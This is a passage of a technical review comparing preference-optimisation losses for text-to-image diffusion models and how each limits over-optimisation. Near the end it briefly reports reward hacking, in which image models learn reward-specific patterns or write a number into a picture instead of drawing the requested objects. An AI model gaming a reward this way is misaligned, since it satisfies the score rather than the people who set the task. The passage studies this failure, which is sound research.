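Adding a small amount of the ordinary denoising loss may help prevent over-optimisation. The researchers did this for the smaller models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but not for Stable Diffusion 3. FID improved from 24.6 to 23.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and worsened only from 24.7 to 26.0 on SDXL. However, the models differ in too many other ways to be sure that the denoising loss made the difference.

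*Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) varied the weight of the contrastive term relative to the denoising loss in models that represent a scene as a set of separate objects. The contrastive term has much the same form as the denoising loss, but it worked well only with a small weight. Raising the weight consistently degraded visual quality, and very large weights destabilised training. The paper hypothesises that a heavily weighted contrastive term makes training favour alignment over what the model has learned about realistic images.

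### Captions that a language model has edited

Captions from other photographs are easy to reject. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses harder mismatched captions. Its method, Text Preference Optimization (TPO), uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to change one element of the correct caption. Gemini may change the objects, their number, material, style, pose or arrangement, or the background, weather or lighting. For example, "inside" might become "outside". TPO instructs Gemini to write a caption that has a different meaning but would still produce a similar-looking picture.

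The DPO form of TPO applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to two captions for one image. The formula is unchanged, but $e^w$ is now the error on the noisy image given the matching caption, and $e^l$ is the error on the same noisy image given the edited caption.

The derivation starts from the probability of a caption given the image and uses Bayes' rule to rewrite it in terms of the probability of the image given the caption. This introduces $p_\theta(x)$, the model's overall probability of producing the image, which cancels because it is the same for both captions. The loss therefore does not change if the image becomes less likely by the same factor under both captions.

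The second form adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which doesn't need pairs. It gives each caption a label $\omega$, which is $+1$ if the caption matches the image and $-1$ if it does not, and maximises a utility between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\mathbb{E}\;\sigma\big(\omega\,[\beta(e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta) - z_0]\big)$$

The reference point $z_0$, which the program treats as a constant, is an estimate of how far the model has already moved from the reference model. The utility grows as the model's error falls below the reference model's error for a matching caption, or rises above it for a mismatched one.

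Cheng Xian and colleagues found that image quality deteriorated after several hundred steps with either form. They attribute this to unstable gradients from the mismatched captions, and cite the work on DPO-Positive, which found a related problem in language models. The analysis of conflicting gradients also predicts a problem. Both captions are paired with the same noisy image and have the same correct noise prediction, and they may differ by a single word. The gradients of their errors should therefore be almost parallel, so raising the error for the mismatched caption will easily raise it for the matching caption too.

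Their remedy is to cap the error on the mismatched caption. In the loss, they replace $e^l_\theta$ with

$$\min\big(e^l_\theta,\; e^l_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_{\text{bound}}\big).$$

If the reference model's error with the mismatched caption is 0.110 and $\lambda_{\text{bound}}$ is 0.010, that caption stops contributing a gradient once the trained model's error reaches 0.120. After that, the loss can fall further only if the model improves with the matching caption. Updates for other images can still raise the error above 0.120, and the loss has no term that lowers it again.

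The clamp also limits the margin in the DPO form to at most $e^w_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_{\text{bound}}$. With a reference error of 0.100 on the matching caption and a scale of 100, the loss cannot fall below about 0.00002, a limit too low to make a visible difference to a loss curve. The clamp affects training by removing the gradient, long before the loss gets near this limit.

The KTO form also needed the clamp, even though its utility was already bounded. The bound limits how much one caption can contribute to the loss, but a mismatched caption's utility still increases whenever its error rises. Although the push on a caption fades as its utility approaches 1, captions that the model has not yet learned to separate still receive a strong push, and all of these updates change the same weights. Limiting the objective's value therefore does not limit the error that training pushes up.

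With the clamp, TPO improved Stable Diffusion 1.5, though part of the improvement came from an earlier stage, in which the researchers trained the model in the ordinary way on a large set of high-quality captioned images. After this stage alone, the model had a higher ImageReward score than the original on 73.8 per cent of prompts in the PartiPrompts test set. Adding TPO raised the figure to 78.8 per cent in its DPO form and 77.3 per cent in its KTO form. For the CLIP score, the figure was 52.4 per cent after the first stage and 57.3 per cent with either form of TPO.

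The kind of edit mattered more than the number of edits. Making two or three edits to a caption instead of one had no consistent effect. Leaving out object edits lowered the CLIP win rate for both forms, while leaving out edits to the spatial arrangement raised the KTO form's HPSv2 win rate from 70.6 to 72.8 per cent. The researchers point out that "left" and "right" can be ambiguous in an image. If the edited caption still describes the image, training pushes the model away from a correct association.

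### Degraded prompts as a source of contrast

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also creates the contrast by altering text, but uses it differently. The version of its method (DDSPO) that needs no preference data deletes 40 to 70 per cent of a prompt $c$ to make a degraded prompt $c^-$. The reference model then generates one image from each prompt. DDSPO adds noise to both images and compares the trained model's predictions with the reference model's.

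The trained model sees the full prompt in both cases. On the noisy image from the full prompt, $x^w$, the loss rewards it for agreeing with the reference model. On the noisy image from the degraded prompt, $x^l$, the loss rewards it for moving away from what the reference model predicts with the degraded prompt. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(R-P))$, with

$$P = \lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x^w,c)\rVert^2,$$

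$$R = \lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l,c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(x^l,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l,c^-) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l,c)\rVert^2.$$

SoftREPA and TPO can both lower their losses by denoising an image better with its own caption. In DDSPO, $P$ is zero at the start of training and cannot fall any further, so all the pressure to change comes from the push. The preferred term only restrains that change, and it does so on images that the reference model generated.

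How well it does so depends on how the predictions move. Let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the changes in the trained model's predictions on the two images, and let $a = \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l,c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l,c^-)$ be the difference that the missing words make. Then

$$R - P = 2\,a\cdot d_l + \lVert d_l\rVert^2 - \lVert d_w\rVert^2.$$

If both predictions shift by the same amount $d$, the squared terms cancel and leave $2\,a\cdot d$. This term grows only linearly with $d$, but the loss still falls however far the model moves in the direction of $a$. Classifier-free guidance amplifies a similar difference when generating images. To test whether the direction alone explains their results, Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict the reference output plus a fixed multiple of this difference. Its GenEval score fell from 0.42 to 0.32, while DDSPO raised the score to 0.50. A different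 multiple might have done better, but the comparison suggests that keeping the two terms separate is useful.

In a small experiment with points in a plane, each condition corresponded to one cluster, and the rejected examples came from neighbouring clusters. DDSPO separated the clusters more clearly than Diffusion-DPO did, but it could shift their centres slightly from the correct positions. Kim and colleagues attribute this side effect to the method pushing each cluster away from its neighbours.

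After DDSPO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 followed prompts better, but its FID against COCO photographs rose from 13.1 to 16.4. Diffusion-DPO, trained on the same generated pairs, did worse than DDSPO on both prompt following, with a GenEval score of 0.48, and FID, at 18.0. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the training prompts, which describe different kinds of pictures from those in COCO, and cite an FID of 64.1 for images generated from prompts in the training collection. This difference cannot explain the similar rise for SoftREPA, which was trained on COCO.

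Counting accuracy fell again on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where DDSPO lowered the counting score from 0.66 to 0.52 while raising the overall GenEval score from 0.71 to 0.74. Kim and colleagues also measured the public SoftREPA checkpoint at 0.18 for counting and 0.67 overall, below the overall score of 0.71 they list for the original model. DDSPO did not reduce counting accuracy on any of the other four models tested, including the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the drop may depend on the model as well as the objective.

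### The missing training curves

None of these three papers plots an image score during training. The clearest evidence of a decline over time is Cheng Xian and colleagues' remark about several hundred steps, but they give no scores for the runs without the clamp. The SoftREPA and DDSPO results come from runs of a set length, up to 30,000 iterations for SoftREPA and usually 100 much larger steps for DDSPO. Kim and colleagues varied $\beta$ for DDSPO and found that smaller values could improve alignment, but values that were too small noticeably damaged the images. This compares separate runs, so it does not show whether quality would peak and fall within one run.

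The TPO results come from the checkpoints that scored best on four measures, using images generated from 500 held-out prompts. The final comparison reports the same kinds of scores on different prompts, so this is a legitimate way to choose a model. But the published scores reveal little about whether quality levelled off or collapsed after those checkpoints.

This selection also affects one of the paper's arguments for caption training. Cheng Xian and colleagues measured how much each model's denoising error increased when they replaced the correct caption with an edited one. Among the models they compared, those with a larger gap tended to have higher image scores. They take this as a sign that having lower error with the correct caption is connected to producing images people like. That may be true of models saved near their best point, but as a single model trains further, the gap could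 keep widening after its images have begun to deteriorate.

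## Bounded objectives and how they compare

Several objectives limit a quantity that can grow freely in Diffusion-DPO: the model's utility, the margin, the error on the rejected image or the error on the preferred image. These limits have different effects. For example, the KTO form of caption training has a bounded utility but still needed a separate clamp on the error for mismatched captions.

Let $a = e^w_{\text{ref}} - e^w_\theta$ be the model's improvement on the preferred image since the start of training, and let $b = e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}}$ be its deterioration on the rejected image. The margin is then $m = a + b$, and the scaled margin is $z = s\,m$. The push of a loss is the rate at which it falls as $z$ grows, so a larger push means a stronger training signal to widen the margin. For Diffusion-DPO, whose loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, the push is $\sigma(-z)$.

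### A limit on the utility

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO, which learns from single images labelled as good or bad. It maximises the same utility as the KTO form of caption training, $\sigma(\omega[s(e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta) - z_0])$, but $\omega$ is now $+1$ for a good image and $-1$ for a bad one. Applying the same function to a pair gives a loss of $1-\sigma(z)$ and a push of $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$.

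The table compares this push with those of Diffusion-DPO and IPO. IPO's loss is $(z - \tfrac12)^2$, where $z$ is the scaled margin, so its push is $1 - 2z$. A negative push means training narrows the margin. The learning rate can rescale a whole column, so the changes within a column matter more than the differences between columns.

| Scaled margin | Log-sigmoid (DPO) | Sigmoid utility (KTO) | Squared loss (IPO) |
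|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 11 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −9 |

At a scaled margin of 5, the log-sigmoid and sigmoid losses have almost the same gradient, so bounding the utility does nothing extra to stop the margin from growing on pairs that the model already separates well. The two losses differ mainly on badly misranked pairs. At −5, the log-sigmoid's gradient is about 150 times as large as the sigmoid's, which is so small that the pair has almost no effect on training. Only the squared loss has a gradient that reverses direction once the margin has passed its target.

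Diffusion-KTO also differs from Diffusion-DPO in treating each image separately, which may matter more than the bound. Suppose the error on a rejected image has risen by a scaled amount of 5 while the error on the preferred image has not changed. Diffusion-DPO gives both images the same weight, 0.007, so training has almost stopped improving the preferred image. Diffusion-KTO still gives the preferred image a weight of 0.25 if $z_0$ is zero.

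The separation helps less once the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image. If the scaled error on that image has risen by 5, Diffusion-KTO gives it a weight of only 0.007, and training hardly reduces the error. At a scale of 2,500, this takes a rise of only 0.002 in the denoising error. Diffusion-DPO would give the image a weight of 0.993 if the error on the rejected image had not changed.

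### A target for the margin

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO for language models in 2023. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, they were concerned that DPO loses a source of regularisation by leaving out the separate reward model, and can end up always giving the same answer. They replaced the reward in the alignment objective with the probability $p$ of winning a comparison:

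$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi,\;Y'\sim\mu}\big[p(Y \succ Y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed source of comparison outputs, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for drift. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the optimal change to the model is finite even when preferences are unanimous.

Suppose there are only two images, people always prefer the first, and $\mu$ produces each of them half the time. If an image compared with itself counts as winning half the time, the first image wins 75 per cent of comparisons and the second wins 25 per cent. The ideal gap between their log-ratios is the difference, 0.5, divided by $\tau$. DPO would need an infinite gap to fit the same votes. IPO uses this finite gap as the target in its loss, where $h$ is the difference between the two log-ratios:

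$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss in the scaled form used in the table. It also describes a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

The target is the same for every pair, so two nearly identical images are meant to end up as far apart as a good picture and a ruined one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small true difference in reward and weakens it for pairs with a large one. If the dataset records disagreement, the effective target shrinks. For example, with 70 votes against 30, the average squared loss is lowest at 40 per cent of the full target.

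A target also limits only the gap between the two outputs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio of their probabilities, but not each probability, near its original value. Both probabilities can therefore fall together. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the gradients of DPO and IPO for networks such as CLIP, and finds that both move an image's representation in the same direction, towards the preferred text and away from the rejected text. Their steps differ only in size until IPO passes its target and reverses direction. Before that point, if conflicting gradients would make a DPO step raise the error on the preferred image, an IPO step would raise it too.

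These gaps may help explain why the win rates of some IPO-trained language models also rose and then fell in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

A fixed target can also stop training too soon. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that when the IPO loss is zero, the model's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected outputs equals the reference model's log-ratio plus the constant $1/(2\tau)$. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected output, the constant may be too small to reverse that preference. In the earlier cartoon example, the reference model was 100 times as likely to make the realistic image as the cartoon. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the target is 2.5, and a model with zero loss would still be about 8 times as likely to make the realistic image. To favour the cartoon, $\tau$ would have to be below about 0.11, and this larger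 target would apply to every other pair too.

Few studies have tested IPO directly on image generators. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an addition to the Diffusion-DPO loss that reduces the influence of unusual preference labels, and reports that it also works well with IPO. This result is about the addition, so it doesn't show whether IPO's squared loss itself would prevent image scores from falling during a long run.

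### Limits on the two errors

*PrefPI* uses a cap similar to the caption clamp in its Diffusion-DPO baseline for robots, whose movements a diffusion model generates. Its loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(s\,[\,a + \min(b, \kappa)\,]\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(\max(b-\kappa,\,0)\big),$$

with a cap $\kappa$ of 0.02 and with $s$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1. The function $\ell$ is the smooth L1 penalty, which is quadratic for small values and linear for large ones. The push is still a sigmoid, now of the capped margin, but beyond the cap it acts only on the preferred sample.

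The second term, which the caption clamp lacks, brings an excessive error back down, but it is weak near the cap. With the usual form of smooth L1, a rise of 0.05 in the rejected sample's error gives a restoring pull of 0.03, compared with a push of about 0.5 before the cap.

*PrefPI* also replaces the reference model after every iteration with the model just trained. The cap therefore limits the rise only within one iteration, so the error on a rejected sample that stayed in the training data for five iterations could rise by 0.10 without penalty. The paper's changes substantially improved stability, but they also included limits on gradient size and averaging of the model's weights, so the cap's contribution is unknown. On three tasks that required new behaviour, the stabilised baseline changed how the robots moved, but consistently less than the paper's main method, which does not push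 the model away from rejected samples.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a smoother limit for language models, called Bounded-DPO. In the DPO loss, it replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The mixture's probability for the rejected response cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even if the trained model never produces that response. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rejected response can therefore contribute at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the log-ratio gap, and any further widening has to come from the preferred response. The share of the rejected response's gradient that the mixture passes on falls gradually, from 50 per cent at the start to about 9 per cent when the response's probability is a tenth of its original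 value.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues designed for language models in 2024, protects the preferred response instead. With denoising errors in place of log-probabilities, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(s\,[\,a + b - \lambda\max(0,\,-a)\,]\big).$$

The extra term is zero as long as the model denoises the preferred image at least as well as the reference model does. Once the error rises above the reference level, the pull on the preferred image becomes $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the push on the rejected one. To first order, a step can then raise the preferred error further only if

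$$g_w\cdot g_l > (1+\lambda)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2.$$

In the earlier example where both errors rose, the dot product was 1.6 and the preferred gradient had length 1, so any $\lambda$ above 0.6 would make the preferred image's error fall instead. Diffusion-SDPO shifts the balance in the same direction by weakening the rejected gradient. But DPOP's penalty applies only when the preferred image's error is above the reference level. If training first lowers that error from the reference level of 0.100 to 0.090, it can rise back to 0.100 without any penalty.

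DPOP's limit is also soft. The penalty raises the loss when the preferred error increases, but a large enough increase in the rejected error can still offset this.

### The same models under each objective

The next table applies these objectives to the five model states from the earlier example, with a scale of 100 and reference errors of 0.100 and 0.110. The utility column shows 1 minus the average utility of the two images, with $z_0$ set to zero. The capped column uses $\kappa = 0.010$ and no restoring penalty, and the DPOP column uses $\lambda = 5$.

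| State of the model | DPO | Utility (KTO) | Squared (IPO) | Rejected error capped | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Better on preferred, worse on rejected | 0.513 | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Better on both | 0.513 | 0.452 | 0.010 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Worse on both | 0.513 | 0.464 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 4.610 |
| Worse on both, far worse on rejected | 0.127 | 0.349 | 2.250 | 0.474 | 0.974 |

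The bounded utility still gives its lowest loss to the model in the last row, whose error on the preferred image has risen by 0.005. The squared loss penalises that model heavily because its margin is four times the target. But it assigns the same loss to the model that became worse on both images as to the two that improved on the preferred image, since all three have the same margin.

The results for the capped loss and DPOP depend on their settings. A cap of 0.010 is too loose here because the last model still has the lowest loss in the column. A cap of 0.004 would raise that model's loss to 0.744, above the starting value. With DPOP, reducing $\lambda$ from 5 to 2 would lower the last model's loss to 0.313 and again make the damaged model look best. How well a method protects the preferred image is therefore hard to judge without knowing the strength of its limit.

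### Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO from the same starting point

The closest controlled comparison on images comes from Cheng Xian and colleagues, who needed baselines for their work on captions. They started both methods from the same fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same data, learning rate and $\beta$. The preferred images came from a collection of high-quality generated pictures. They generated the rejected images by giving the fine-tuned model edited captions. They also tried giving it the original captions, and giving edited captions to the stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5.

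The table shows how often each model's image scored higher than the original Stable Diffusion 1.5's on the 400 HPSv2 test prompts.

| Training after fine-tuning | Source of rejected images | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.75% | 76.00% | 76.25% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Fine-tuned model, edited captions | 59.00% | 70.00% | 77.00% |
| Diffusion-KTO | Fine-tuned model, edited captions | 76.00% | 76.75% | 80.25% |
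| Diffusion-DPO | Fine-tuned model, original captions | 54.75% | 68.00% | 75.75% |
| Diffusion-KTO | Fine-tuned model, original captions | 76.50% | 75.50% | 80.75% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5, edited captions | 76.50% | 74.50% | 79.50% |
| Diffusion-KTO | Stable Diffusion 3.5, edited captions | 72.25% | 75.00% | 77.25% |

With edited captions and rejected images from the fine-tuned model, Diffusion-DPO lost almost 17 percentage points on HPSv2, while Diffusion-KTO gained a quarter of a point, or one prompt out of 400. On the three other prompt sets, Diffusion-DPO lost 10 to 15 points and Diffusion-KTO stayed within about 4 points of the starting model.

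Not all of the scores fell. Diffusion-DPO slightly raised the PickScore win rate and also raised the win rates for CLIP and aesthetic quality. A researcher who looked only at PickScore would have concluded that both methods helped.

When the rejected images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Diffusion-DPO no longer reduced the HPSv2 win rate and did better than Diffusion-KTO. This may be because pushing the fine-tuned model away from its own images damages its ordinary output, while another generator's images are different enough for the push to do less harm. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that the choice of rejected images can matter as much as the choice of objective.

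The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the bounded utility, because Diffusion-KTO's reference point or its separate weight for each image could account for the result. An experiment that kept the pairs and changed only the log-sigmoid to a sigmoid would be more informative.

Cheng Xian and colleagues also quote results from the paper that introduced DSPO, where the models were trained on human choices from Pick-a-Pic. On PartiPrompts, the HPSv2 win rate was 85.7 per cent for ordinary training on the preferred images, 66.5 per cent for Diffusion-DPO and 86.2 per cent for Diffusion-KTO. In both sets of results, Diffusion-KTO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO but about the same as a model trained without any rejected images.

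*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* reports a user study in which raters preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those from ordinary fine-tuning 72 per cent of the time, to those from Diffusion-DPO 69 per cent and to those from the original model 75 per cent. Automated scores that rate Diffusion-KTO and ordinary fine-tuning as equal may therefore miss some of Diffusion-KTO's benefit.

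### A wider comparison of objectives

Fu and colleagues compared more objectives on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the average ImageReward scores.

| Objective | What it limits | HPSv2 prompts | PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No alignment training | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | No rejected images | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-KTO | Utility of each image | 0.56 | 0.57 |
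| DPOP | Rise in preferred error, through a penalty | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| MaPO | Score of each image | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Diffusion-DPO | None of these | 0.17 | 0.26 |

This ranking is uncontrolled because it mixes released checkpoints with the researchers' own implementations of DPOP and MaPO. The models may therefore differ in training length, learning rate and tuning as well as in their objectives. The 0.56 for Diffusion-KTO may also be unreliable, because four of its five scores on the HPSv2 prompts are identical to its scores on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, probably through a copying error. On PartiPrompts, where the figures do not have this problem, Diffusion-KTO is almost level with ordinary fine-tuning.

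DPOP did better than Diffusion-DPO, as one would expect if protecting the preferred image helps, but it did much worse than fine-tuning on preferred images alone. Fu and colleagues suggest that DPOP's rule, which was designed for language models, does not fully suit diffusion training. A poorly chosen penalty strength could also explain the gap.

The order changed on SDXL, where ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the score. MaPO scored 0.97 on the HPSv2 prompts, below Diffusion-DPO's 1.02, so an advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not necessarily carry over to a stronger model.

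### Avoiding a decline and learning less

Language models provide a clearer view of a bounded objective over time. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, introduced a loss called SquaredPO. Despite its name, it keeps DPO's log-sigmoid and has no squared target for the margin. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the trained model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, divided by the reference model's, the loss is

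$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\log r_w}{r_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log r_l}{r_l}\right).$$

SquaredPO replaces DPO's $\log r$ with $(\log r)/r$, where $r$ is how many times as likely a response is as before training. This expression peaks at 0.37 when $r$ is 2.7, so the model gains nothing by making a preferred response more likely than that. The penalty for making a preferred response less likely grows faster than in DPO. If the response becomes a tenth as likely, the expression is −23, compared with −2.3 in DPO.

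SquaredPO's loss also gets close to zero much sooner than DPO's when the rejected response's probability drops sharply. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, making the rejected response 100 times less likely adds 4.6 to the scaled margin in SquaredPO, compared with 0.046 in DPO. SquaredPO's loss therefore flattens after a moderate change, while DPO's continues to fall.

Pipano and colleagues derived the loss from an analysis of the drift penalty. They prove that the DPO loss can also arise from an objective that penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every solution to this objective makes the compared responses at most 0.37 times as likely as under the reference model. Replacing KL divergence with the penalty behind SquaredPO raises this limit to 1, so the preferred responses no longer have to become less likely. They prove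 that such a penalty is necessary to prevent the decrease, but not that it is sufficient.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts over four passes through the data. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to those of the original model 51.8 per cent of the time after one pass, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. For SquaredPO, the figures were 50.8, 50.6 and 51.0 per cent.

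SquaredPO clearly prevented the decline but produced almost no improvement over the original model. DPO was slightly ahead after one pass, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so better settings might allow it to learn more. They tested win rates on only one model and dataset, and trained a small set of added weights.

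Preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, though by less than under DPO. The main difference was that far fewer of them kept declining. Among preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6 per cent lost more in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. With a much smaller model and another dataset, the figures were 35.6 and 1.6 per cent. This supports the idea that the growing penalty reverses these losses, but there is no equivalent test for image models.

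### Bad labels and biased judges

Limiting the objective does not separate correct preference labels from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested how much wrong labels matter by swapping the preferred and rejected images in some Pick-a-Pic pairs before running Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward fell from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.05 with 10 per cent of pairs swapped, 0.00 with 20 per cent and −0.05 with 30 per cent. By their calculation, swapping 20 per cent removed about half of the improvement from training. SDXL's score fell from 0.87 to 0.70 with 20 per cent swapped.

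The gradient table suggests that bounded losses would respond differently to wrong labels. Models tend to learn the common, correctly labelled pairs first, so a mislabelled pair is likely to develop a negative margin. The sigmoid loss then gives that pair little gradient, which is useful, but it can do the same to a difficult pair whose label is correct. The squared loss has its largest gradients on badly misranked pairs, so it would push the model strongly towards fitting the wrong labels. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so neither loss's gradient depends on whether a label is correct.

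Zhang and colleagues try to make this distinction by comparing the predictions of several saved versions of the model. Their method gives less weight to a pair when these predictions differ from its label and from one another. In a test with 20 per cent of the labels swapped, the pairs it ranked as most suspicious contained a higher proportion of swapped labels.

Disagreement between versions is less useful when the labels are consistently biased. If a scoring network that favoured saturated colours chose the preferred images, the model could learn that preference quickly and predict it with confidence. A cap on the margin or on the rejected error would limit how far each pair pushes the model towards saturated colours, but it would not correct the bias.

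## Training directly on a learned image reward

Training directly on an image score involves generating and scoring new images as the model changes, so if the scores begin to fall, later updates usually correct the decline. Diffusion-DPO doesn't generate and score new images during training, so PickScore and HPSv2 could fall while its loss kept improving. In direct reward training, the reward being trained on usually keeps rising, and the damage appears in other scores, in the variety of the images, or only on visual inspection.

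### Following the reward's gradient

A scoring network is differentiable, so the program can calculate which change to the image would raise the score fastest. The chain rule turns this into a change to the model's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(c,x_0) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

The second factor is demanding to compute because the finished image $x_0$ depends on the weights through every denoising step. Storing the intermediate results of dozens of steps can take more memory than a graphics processor has.

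ReFL avoids the problem by passing the gradient through a single late step. DRaFT (Clark et al., 2023) passes it through either the whole sampling process or only the last few steps (Passaro, Lee et al., 2026, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*). AlignProp (Prabhudesai et al., 2023) also passes the gradient through the sampling process, but randomly varies the number of steps. It saves memory by training a small set of added weights and by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

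The number of steps matters because the early, noisy steps largely determine an image's layout and how many objects it contains, while the late steps refine texture. So a gradient that reaches only the late steps mainly teaches the model to change surface appearance.

These methods learn quickly because the gradient specifies exactly how to change the image. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothesis from earlier work that this precision may also make them more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. The paper also notes that models trained with DRaFT sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward.

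### Policy gradients and group comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so it also works with rewards that have no usable gradient, such as an object count. DDPO (Black et al., 2023) treats each denoising step as a random choice with a known probability, and training makes the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely. In one experiment, a model that could interpret images judged whether a picture showed the requested number of animals. The image model learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

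Flow-matching models normally generate images deterministically, which leaves no random choices to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore used an equivalent random process, as in the flow-matching version of the DPO loss. The program generates a group of $G$ images for each prompt and converts their rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

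An image with a positive advantage scored above its group's average, and training makes the steps that produced it more likely. If four images score 18, 20, 22 and 24, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 21.0, 21.1, 21.2 and 21.3 give the same advantages. When images are this similar, a scoring network may be unable to rank them reliably, and its errors can then determine the direction of the update.

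For each denoising step, let $\rho$ be the step's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the image. Flow-GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The clipping removes the incentive to make a good image's steps more likely once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, or a bad image's steps less likely once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. The KL term is proportional to the squared difference between the current and reference models' velocity predictions. Unlike $\beta$ in the DPO loss, it applies to images the model itself generates.

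Generating so many images is slow, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training instead of the usual 40. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. They kept 40 steps for the finished model.

### Rising rewards and falling quality

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the KL penalty. The GenEval reward relies on an object detector, and the text reward compares the words in the picture with the words requested. Both apply fixed rules to the output of a recognition system. The third, PickScore, is learned from human preferences.

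The table gives the trained score on test prompts and three other scores on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. DeQA is a network that rates image quality.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Trained score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | None | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
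| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Before training, the model scored 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on text accuracy. Without the penalty, training on either score raised that score while the three other scores fell. The scoring rules do not measure how good a picture looks, so an ugly picture with the right objects can get a full score.

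The PickScore runs failed differently. All three other scores rose even without the penalty, and Liu and colleagues think this is probably because PickScore overlaps with them. But the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures, a loss of variety that average scores would not reveal.

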